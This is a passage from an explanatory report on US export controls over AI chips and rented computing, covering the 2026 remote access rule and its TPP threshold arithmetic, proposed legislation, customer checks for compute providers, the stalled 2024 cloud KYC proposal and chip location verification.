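Some customers had already passed the threshold when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The operators of their data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue the service. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat works even against foreign companies that BIS cannot easily fine, because they will want more American chips. Whether BIS can also punish them for earlier deployments is disputed. Qualifying shipments already in transit on 19 November have until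 21 December 2026 to arrive.

The remote access duty does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters to large Chinese internet companies with customers abroad, but their suppliers would find it hard to check that the chips are used only for this purpose. A company can use the same chips to rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and a compute provider does not normally see its customers' code. The provider could put the permitted use in the contract and look for power and traffic patterns that don't fit it, but neither measure would be conclusive.

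### Counting chips and linked sites

A tenant renting H100s passes the threshold with its 760th chip, since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so the tenant passes it with the 95th server.

Nvidia's more recent Blackwell Ultra is considerably more powerful. In the version that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, each chip performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers:

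TPP at 8 bits = 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

TPP at 4 bits = 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The higher result counts, so 200 chips come to exactly 12,000,000 TPP, and a 201st puts the tenant over the threshold. Two full racks provide 8.6 million TPP and three provide nearly 13 million. Nvidia has announced a training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, its next generation. That gives each chip a TPP of 140,000 and sets the limit at 85 chips, so a tenant could rent one 72-chip rack without passing the threshold, but not two.

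Linked sites can change the result. Suppose a provider has data centres in Warsaw and Kraków and rents H100s in both to the European subsidiary of a Chinese company.

| Site | H100s rented to the subsidiary | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 450 | 7,110,000 |
| Kraków | 350 | 5,530,000 |
| Both together | 800 | 12,640,000 |

Neither site exceeds the threshold if the two operate separately, but the provider needs a licence if it runs them as one system that moves jobs between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau companies from the rest. That would make the total easier to control, though customers might lose some of the efficiency of a shared network.

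The original order for 800 H100s has several possible outcomes. Those below assume that nobody involved is on a restricted list and that BIS's rules on military and weapons uses do not apply.

| Buyer and use of the 800 H100s | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company serving European customers | No | Neither destination, owner nor use triggers a duty |
| Polish subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | The parent's headquarters |
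| Polish company renting 400 to a Chinese company | No | 6.3 million TPP is below the threshold |
| Polish company renting all 800 to a Chinese company | Yes | 12.6 million TPP is above the threshold |
| Malaysian company serving Malaysian banks | Yes | The destination |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a US company serving the same banks | No, but with reports | The exemption for US-owned recipients |
| The same subsidiary renting all 800 to a Chinese company | Yes | The exemption covers the destination, not the use |

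The last row is particularly relevant to American cloud companies in South-East Asia. BIS describes the exemption as relief from the licence requirement for the five countries, so it does not exempt an American-owned data centre from § 744.24.

### How rented computing came under export control

For most of the history of cloud computing, a provider could assume that renting out a machine was not an export. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A user abroad received the results of a computation but not the machine. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS reasoned similarly about software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if they could not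 download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This did little to weaken export controls while they mainly covered weapons parts and machine tools, which are of little use from a distance. But a laboratory can train an AI model just as well on a chip 3,000 kilometres away. When the United States restricted sales of powerful chips to China in October 2022, it left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad.

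Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. Before November 2026, a company that only rented servers to Chinese companies had no need to hide it.

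In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to limit how much computing power most countries could have. The rule put close allies in the first of three tiers, Macau and the D:5 countries in the third, and all other countries in the second. Perkins Coie reports that BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP for each second-tier country, equal to about 50,000 high-end chips, and would double it for a government that gave certain assurances. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models.

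Chip companies and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. But it did not repeal the text, so for eighteen months lawyers had to advise clients on unenforced regulations. The November 2026 rule removed most of that text, including the control on model weights.

The Diffusion Rule limited quantities by country. A second-tier country could have used its quota to serve almost any lawful customer, and a company that served only local hospitals could have found the quota exhausted. Section 744.24 restricts supply according to the customer and doesn't cap a country's total. It is therefore a narrower control, but a provider has to know much more about its customers to comply.

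BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Who wrote the rule does not affect a supplier's duty to comply, but suppliers with questions may wonder whether BIS alone can answer them.

### Controlling the chips or controlling access

Under the new rule, BIS still controls the movement of chips and changes in their use, but a known purpose of serving certain customers at scale is now a reason to require a licence. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is convenient shorthand but legally wrong in a way that matters to suppliers. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

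This leaves a gap for chips inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia and operates them from Shanghai, nobody has exported, reexported or transferred a chip within a foreign country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would close that gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. Those items include chips in Virginia. Under the bill, BIS could also regulate rentals below 12,000,000 TPP without relying on a later shipment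 or change of use.

The Act would leave BIS to write the rules on which customers need a licence, and those rules could be narrow or very broad. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects providers to have to verify more customers and document more individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology, which calls remote access an easy way around the chip controls in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expects checks like those that banks carry out.

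The Act is not law. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, and Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among upcoming legislation on 4 December 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The large House majority suggests they could get enough votes.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions on China but argues that badly designed ones would damage American interests and that politicians are not thinking through the consequences. If every rental could need a licence, foreign customers with no connection to China might avoid American cloud companies. Much would depend on whether BIS kept a high threshold.

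### Licensed sales to China

While BIS was moving towards stricter rules on rentals, it made some direct sales to China easier. Until January 2026, it normally refused licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, it considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, but Blackwell Ultra's TPP of 60,000 is too high.

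Sellers still need a licence, and they must meet several conditions to get this more favourable review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The seller also has to show that production for China will not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

An independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are what the vendor says they are. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that the tests must take place in the United States, in a laboratory that no company from Macau or a D:5 country controls. The laboratory can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. The Chinese buyer must secure the chips physically and screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

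That last condition is hard to verify. The laboratory can measure a chip in the United States but cannot determine who will log in to it in Shenzhen a year later, so the seller and BIS would depend largely on the buyer's records.

The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the sales more generally, arguing that they give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and create ambiguity for enforcement. It is odd that a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s for use in China while BIS treats 760 H100s in Warsaw as a national security risk if the same company rents them. But both transactions now require a licence, so BIS can review and refuse either one. How much this safeguard helps depends on what BIS approves. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes US policy as torn between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path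 more likely than either. Vendors should probably plan for rules that change with relations between the two governments.

The AI Overwatch Act, which its backers have added to the annual defence bill, would give Congress a say in licences to sell advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, much as it has in arms sales. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, the administration would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so the main effect would often be delay and publicity. A vendor could no longer start shipping as soon as BIS approved a sale. The provision could change in negotiations over the defence bill, and it will take effect only if the final law includes it. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with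 confirming where chips are after sale.

### Criticism of the threshold and the choice of countries

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. The threshold looks low if the aim is to stop frontier training. At 16-bit precision, 760 H100s have a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Assume that a training run achieves 40% of the peak, or 3 × 10¹⁷. The time needed for 10²⁶ operations, the size at which President Biden's order required developers to report a model, is then:

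10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

No laboratory would train a frontier model that way. But many ordinary businesses could want 760 H100s, and fewer than 90 Rubin chips would be enough to bring them under the rule.

BIS has reason not to set a higher threshold, because it aims to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A model with 600 billion parameters can run on eight H100s, so 760 chips could run 95 copies. A government worried about automated cyberattacks has reason to care about that many copies of a strong model. A higher threshold would also make it easier to assemble a large cluster from several rentals that each stayed below it.

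Even the present threshold leaves room for this. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,500 in all, without any provider exceeding 12,000,000 TPP. Training one model across all of them would be slow because the machines would have to exchange data constantly over ordinary networks. Running a finished model would be much easier because each copy can work independently. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published *No Red Flags*, expects Chinese laboratories to shift towards training at home and running models overseas. If they do, the threshold will be least effective against running models, the use that best justifies setting it so low. Providers might have to ask whether a customer rents elsewhere, though most could not check the answer.

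Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises a different objection to the choice of countries, which is that BIS doesn't set out its evidence for each one. Singapore is a trading hub, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, but these facts don't show that their governments tolerate smuggling. The article also questions how much of the problem more licensing would solve, compared with better enforcement of the rules that already existed.

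Trade statistics supply some of the missing evidence. Nanos and colleagues found that China's figure for imports of Taiwanese-made servers was 75 times higher than Taiwan's figure for server exports to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first and China records where the goods were made. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much.

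This is fairly persuasive for Malaysia and Indonesia, although the customs category also includes ordinary servers. For Singapore, the evidence is the Megaspeed case. The evidence offered for Thailand and Brazil is much thinner. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of diverted chips is reexport from the United States, which a licence requirement for five other countries would not address directly.

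BIS could reply that smugglers change countries and that it has to act on risk before it can prove each case, which fits its power to add countries to the list. Commerce also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. That gives the five governments a reason to police the trade themselves, but BIS has not said what they must do to get off the list.

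In the meantime, a Malaysian cloud company with only Malaysian customers needs a licence for its next server, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia needs only to have the shipment reported. This difference may help American cloud companies win business in the region. It also makes some sense for security, because BIS can more easily investigate and punish a company with American headquarters.

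The rule affected business quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure overstates the harm to legitimate trade, because some of the business would have served customers BIS meant to stop, and some may return once BIS grants licences.

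BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers must have their licences by 17 February. If the comments persuade BIS to move the threshold, it would have only four weeks after the comment period closes to do so before that deadline.

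## Checking who the customer is

Whether a deal needs a licence depends largely on facts about the customer, such as where it has its headquarters and what it will do with the chips. Suppliers establish these facts through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice that began in banking. No general US law requires chip vendors or compute providers to carry out full KYC checks. But a supplier breaks export law if it supplies a customer without a required licence, and choosing not to ask gives it little protection under the legal definition of "knowledge". BIS explicitly requires customer checks mainly through conditions on particular licences.

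### The steps of a full check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' routine to computing. Combined with what export law requires, a full check has seven steps:

1. Verify the customer's identity. The supplier collects the registered name, proof of incorporation, tax number, office address and directors' names, and compares them with the government register instead of trusting the customer's copies.
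2. Trace the ownership through every holding company to the ultimate parent, and find out where that parent has its headquarters.
3. Ask in writing what the customer will run, where the machines will be and who else will use them.
4. Compare the answers with the size of the order.
5. Screen everyone in the deal, including directors, owners and freight forwarders, against the Treasury's sanctions lists and the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology.
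6. Record the questions, the answers and the name of whoever approved the deal. Exporters must keep their export records for five years.
7. Repeat the check when the customer changes hands, orders much more computing or starts to use it differently.

Ownership is usually the hardest part because different rules use different tests. The test for AI chips is where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and a legal commentary on Mondaq advises exporters to identify both headquarters before shipment. The affiliates rule applies if listed companies own at least 50% of the customer. BIS suspended that rule, but the suspension may have ended in November. Bank-style checks involve identifying "beneficial owners", the individuals who control a company or own at least 25% of it.

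Suppose five investors each own 20% of a customer in Singapore. Under the banks' 25% test, none of them is a beneficial owner by shareholding alone, and the company may have no parent. But if three of the five are on the Entity List, they own 60% between them, so the affiliates rule would cover the customer whenever the rule is in force. A supplier that used only the 25% test would miss this.

A supplier may have reason to think that a restricted company owns part of its customer but be unable to find out what percentage. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*, the supplier must then establish that the affiliates rule does not apply, obtain a licence or find an exception before it goes ahead.

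### The warning signs BIS has published

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on recognising buyers who might divert AI chips. Besides the missing addresses and inadequate power supplies already mentioned, BIS warns about customers that first bought such chips after the October 2022 controls, and customers with little or no online presence. It also warns about compute providers that cannot confirm that their users are headquartered outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS advises sellers to check when a customer was founded and who owns it, and to obtain written statements about who will use the chips.

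Under a separate BIS policy statement from the same month, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that someone will use its chips to train a model for a company from an arms-embargoed country, and that the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This can apply to a sale to a foreign cloud company and to an American who helps with the training.

The guidance is not a regulation, and a supplier does not break the law just by selling to a young company without a website. But if the chips later turn up in China, BIS can cite the published list as evidence that the supplier ignored signs it should have noticed. Many of the signs also fit honest start-ups, since nearly every new AI company was founded after October 2022. A supplier that sees them should therefore ask further questions and use the answers to decide whether to sell.

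### A new company orders 1,000 chips

A hypothetical company in Lisbon wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. It has no known customers and says it will develop software for reading medical scans. The order comes to 60 million TPP, five times the threshold in the remote access rule.

| Step | What the vendor finds | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company is four months old and has one director | The register has no such company, or the director cannot prove who he is |
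| Ownership | A holding company in Cyprus owns all the shares | The company will not say who owns the holding company |
| Intended use | Training and running medical software | The company cannot describe its software or name its engineers |
| Size of the order | Far more computing than the software needs | The company has no credible explanation |
| Location | A leased hall outside Lisbon | The landlord denies the lease, or the hall lacks the power |
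| Restricted lists | No matches | A listed party is involved and BIS has not licensed the deal |
| Payment | A trading company in Hong Kong will pay | The company cannot explain why, or the payer turns out to be the real buyer |

Comparing the size of an order with its stated purpose takes some arithmetic. If a large medical model takes 10²³ operations to train, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a thousand chips would finish in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. The company might have a good reason to want them for years, perhaps because it plans to rent most of them out. In that case it is a compute provider, and the vendor needs to know about the company's customers too. Renting out just over 200 of the chips to Chinese companies would exceed the threshold.

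The location is easier to check. A thousand of these chips fill about 14 racks, which draw nearly 2 megawatts before cooling. If the landlord says the hall has 300 kilowatts, the company probably plans to run most of the chips somewhere else.

Finding no match for this company on the restricted-party lists means little, because it was formed less than five months ago and BIS could not have listed it before then. Checking the names of its owner and director is more useful, because these people may have a history that predates the company.

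The vendor should not refuse merely because the company is new. If the holding company belongs to a German investor who can show where the money came from, the landlord confirms the power supply and the Hong Kong payment has an innocent explanation, the vendor can sell. If the owner is a company in Shenzhen, the vendor needs a licence and will probably not get one, because BIS reviews applications to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China with a presumption of denial, as it confirmed in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If the company will not say who the owner is, the vendor should refuse, even if the other answers are satisfactory.

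A compute provider has more room for compromise with the same customer than a chip vendor, which cannot easily take its chips back. The provider could rent the company 100 chips, see whether the use fits the description and add more later.

### When a reseller stands in between

When a cloud provider sells through a reseller, only the reseller knows the user's name, and it may not want to share it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, pointed out in comments to the Commerce Department that resellers guard their customer lists closely. The supplier that would receive the list may also compete with the reseller.

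The supplier therefore has to check the reseller and then make sure that the reseller checks its own customers. Their contract can require the reseller to do these checks, keep the records, pass on the names of large users and forbid further resale without permission. It can also give the supplier the right to inspect the records and cut off service. To protect the reseller's customer list, an independent auditor could inspect the records instead and tell the supplier only about customers that raise a problem. But the supplier needs to know the name and ultimate parent of any customer large enough to affect a licence.

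A company can build on rented computing without being a reseller. The coalition gives the example of a firm that rents servers to run its own application. Users can upload files to the application but cannot run their own software on it. That firm is the customer, and checking all its users would achieve little.

### How Shenzhen University reached restricted chips

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had bought access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary. Nvidia could not ship either chip to China without a licence. According to a procurement document dated March 2024, the university spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to the chips. It bought the service from a Chinese company called Yunda Technology, not from Amazon. Amazon told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws.

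A full check would have given Amazon the university's name, but it probably would not have obliged Amazon to act. Chinese organisations could still lawfully rent restricted chips, as Heim and Egan (2023) had told BIS three months before the purchase in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Amazon could have refused the university under its own policy, but serving it would have been a legal problem only if Amazon had also known of something such as a military or weapons use.

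The purchase was also small. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, which is low for 2024, $28,000 pays for 7,000 hours on an H100. A server with eight chips would use that up in about five weeks. With each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total is:

7,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10²² operations

That is a ten-thousandth of President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Eight chips are also far fewer than the 760 H100s at which the remote access rule now applies. The case shows that a Chinese university could lawfully use chips it could not lawfully import, but it is weak evidence that anyone trained a frontier model this way.

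Small rentals could matter more in aggregate. Heim and Egan proposed that the Commerce Department have compute providers report every six months how much computing customers in each region rent, including customers too small to need a full check. A sharp rise in small rentals by Chinese customers might mean that developers were splitting up large projects, or moving minor work abroad to free their own chips for training.

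### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make compute providers check their largest customers, wherever those customers were. Their plan would cover companies that rent out enough AI chips to train a frontier model, which in 2023 meant a handful of firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They left open whether it should cover companies that train models on their own machines.

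Providers could keep the number of checks small by checking only customers whose total operations exceed a threshold. They can estimate that total from the chip-hours they bill. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and in their later paper they supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the rate assumed above, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a customer would need roughly 70 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few customers spend that much, and those that do normally negotiate with a sales team first.

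Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it. For those in between, a provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and complete the check before the customer reached it. If the check was not complete by then, the provider would cut off access.

The running total is only a rough guide to the size of a model, because developers also use computing for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may need two to four times as much computing as the final training run, so a customer that reaches 10²⁶ operations may have used only a quarter to a half of them for that run.

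Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but would report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include:

- a place on the Entity List or a US sanctions list;
- owners, directors or senior managers with strong ties to a country of concern;
- internet addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to or from it;
- money from an unclear source;
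- a request for much more computing than today's leading models need.

Some of these factors are broad. A start-up could be reported just because a scientist on its board also works at a Chinese university. Egan and Heim treat a report as a reason for officials to look more closely, not as grounds for refusal, but a nervous provider might drop the customer anyway. The government would need to explain how much weight each factor carries.

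Egan and Heim want providers to share information so that they can catch customers who split their work among several providers, but this sharing could raise problems under competition law. One technical answer is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It works only if the customer uses a recognisable identity with both providers, so it depends on good identity checks.

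Heim and Egan's approach to China was less restrictive than the one BIS took in 2026. They advised against barring whole countries from large rentals and would have required licences only for companies on the Entity List. They argued that a provider can end a rental at any time, and that a ban would push Chinese developers towards chips and clouds outside American control. The remote access rule is broader and starts at a much smaller scale. It measures the computing power a customer has at one time, not the total it has used.

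### Lessons from banks, and their limits

American banks must identify their customers and the people who own business customers, look harder at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports from banks rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the reports required for transactions above $10,000, and Congress made this a crime.

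Compute providers would have far fewer customers to check than banks do, because only a few organisations can pay for a frontier training run, while a bank may have millions of customers who could launder money. Checks limited to frontier customers would cost a tiny fraction of the estimated $40.7 billion that banks and other financial firms in the United States spent on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

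In other ways, a provider has much less to help it identify suspicious customers than a bank does. A bank knows the amount of a transfer and the account it goes to, which are often the facts an investigator needs. A provider knows how many chips a customer used but not what the customer made with them, and some providers sell "confidential computing" designed to keep even the provider from seeing the customer's data. Banks also work with police and financial intelligence units in 166 countries and territories, which have decades of experience recognizing money laundering. Nobody has a comparable record of dangerous AI projects for providers to learn from.

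Shell companies are a problem for both industries. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. A supplier that wants to know who owns a new Delaware company still has to ask the company.

### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

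In January 2024, BIS proposed a KYC rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service, the closest the US government has come to a general KYC rule for computing. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Foreign resellers may not know who their users are, which leaves investigators with nobody to question. The proposal grew out of an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, after Russian hackers broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. President Biden's order on AI added duties for foreign resellers and large training runs.

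The proposal would require each provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would obtain a name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and log the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would collect the same information about anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The provider could verify this information with documents or by other means, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme would have to set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not reach that belief. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

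The provider would also be responsible for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would need its own written programme, which the provider would have to produce within ten days if the Commerce Department asked. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers would count as providers themselves, but foreign subsidiaries of American companies would be covered only if they counted as resellers.

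A separate duty would require providers to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreigner train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the training run's expected number of operations, dates and chip type. It would also describe how the customer protected its model's weights, and any thefts in the past four years. AGORA's copy of the text, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), includes BIS's example of an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The company would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

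The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for a country with many malicious users. But providers would have had 180 days to comply, and a target that can change servers in an afternoon could have moved long before then.

Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. For a $140 million training run, the maximum would have been $280 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) called the cross-border data collection unprecedented in cloud computing. It also noted concern that American providers would lose business because no ally had announced similar rules.

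### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized firms, asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the definition of infrastructure was so loose that it might cover blogging platforms and online storage. BIS estimated that the rule would affect as few as 25 providers, and it expected two full-time employees to monitor all the providers affected. The coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 companies was a better match for the businesses the rule would cover.

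The coalition also objected that limiting the checks to foreigners would still lead providers to collect information from everyone, because a provider cannot know that a customer is American until it has checked. The rule did not say how much checking was enough, so the coalition expected large companies to check too much for fear of penalties and small ones to face constant legal uncertainty.

BIS had already tried to address similar complaints from a 2021 consultation. It let providers fit their programmes to their size and risks, and it dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers. Small resellers could adopt their supplier's programme, and providers with good systems against abuse could apply for an exemption. The coalition replied that the exemption might take more work than complying with the rule, and that BIS might not grant it.

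BIS and the coalition also disagreed about cost. BIS estimated that each review would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey of global banks in which a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The banks' figures are surely too high for someone renting a small server, but they may be realistic for a company with a complicated ownership structure. Even $4,500 is a trivial expense for a customer about to spend $140 million.

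The coalition's best evidence came from a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, which concluded in 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce hackers' abuse of American servers. That is plausible, because a hacker needs only a cheap server and a stolen identity. But the finding is a much weaker argument against checks on large training runs, where the customer has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars.

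Providers also said they could not tell whether a customer was training the kind of model the rule described, particularly as BIS had not yet published the technical definition. The coalition wanted to rely on a signed statement from the customer. This seems reasonable if the provider must still question a statement that does not fit the size of the order. A false statement would at least give investigators evidence of deceit.

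Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, pointed out that officials could defend the rule as narrow, because at first only a few foreign companies could afford to train the most advanced models. This defense answers the complaint about training reports but not the one about identity checks, because those checks applied to every foreign account, however small. In 2023, Egan and Heim had suggested a better division, with light checks for ordinary customers and thorough checks for those above a threshold.

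Foreign governments worried instead that American companies would pass details of the work of developers in their countries to Washington. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French experts warned that the plan threatened trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. They suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information. American providers would then confirm only that a customer had filed its report.

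### What became of the proposal

BIS had hoped to issue a final rule by the end of 2024 but did not. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the Biden order. BIS appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. American providers therefore have no duty under it.

Trump's 2021 order still provides a basis for the proposal's identity checks on foreign customers and its restrictions on malicious users. The reports on training runs and the specific duties for foreign resellers came from the revoked order, so BIS would need another legal basis for them. The Remote Access Security Act might supply one for some foreign customers if Congress passes it.

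### Customer checks as a condition of sales to China

BIS has since imposed KYC duties through individual licences. Morgan Lewis observes that the Trump administration has applied many of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's requirements deal by deal instead of to everyone. For example, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it approved chip sales to some Middle Eastern countries.

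The most detailed terms cover the H200 and similar chips bound for China. Under the January 2026 rule, a vendor that wants case-by-case review must describe to BIS how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing, the vendor must also list the intended remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The vendor must verify that the buyer will not give restricted military users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The buyer also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

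These terms go further than the 2024 proposal because they cover both who customers are and what they do with a finished model. The terms still depend largely on the Chinese buyer's own records, although BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of each certification by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

A cloud company gains and loses customers every day, but the rule sets no timetable for updating the list of remote users after BIS grants the licence. BIS could require regular updates as a condition of each licence.

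## Confirming where chips are after they are sold

A customer that passes every check before a sale can still move the chips afterwards. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald described a common route. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. The vendor's records may look normal because they end at the first destination.

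Location verification means any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. No general US law requires it yet. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require location verification from some overseas customers. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would make the Commerce Department require some form of it for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

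### Signed statements and site visits

The cheapest method is an attestation, a signed statement from a company that it still has all its chips, which requires little more than a good inventory. The statement doesn't prove that the company has the chips, so its value depends on what the signer would lose by lying. A publicly traded American cloud company whose executives are within reach of US prosecutors would lose a great deal, while a four-month-old company with one director would lose almost nothing.

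In an on-site audit, an inspector visits the data centre and compares the machines with the vendor's shipping records. This is better evidence, and the inspector does not have to look at every machine. Suppose a site should have 12,500 servers and the owner has secretly sold 5% of them. If the inspector picks 60 servers at random, the chance that all 60 are present is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If the owner has sold only 1%, the inspector needs to check about 300 servers for the same chance. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, which is reasonable for a site worth billions of dollars. Visiting every small data centre in South-East Asia would be much harder, especially for BIS, whose resources Transformer describes as extremely constrained.

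An audit only shows where the chips were on the day of the inspection. An owner that knows the date in advance can borrow machines for the visit, and an owner that passes can sell its chips afterward. Labels are easy to copy, so a careful inspector would check the electronic identity built into each chip.

### Timing a signal

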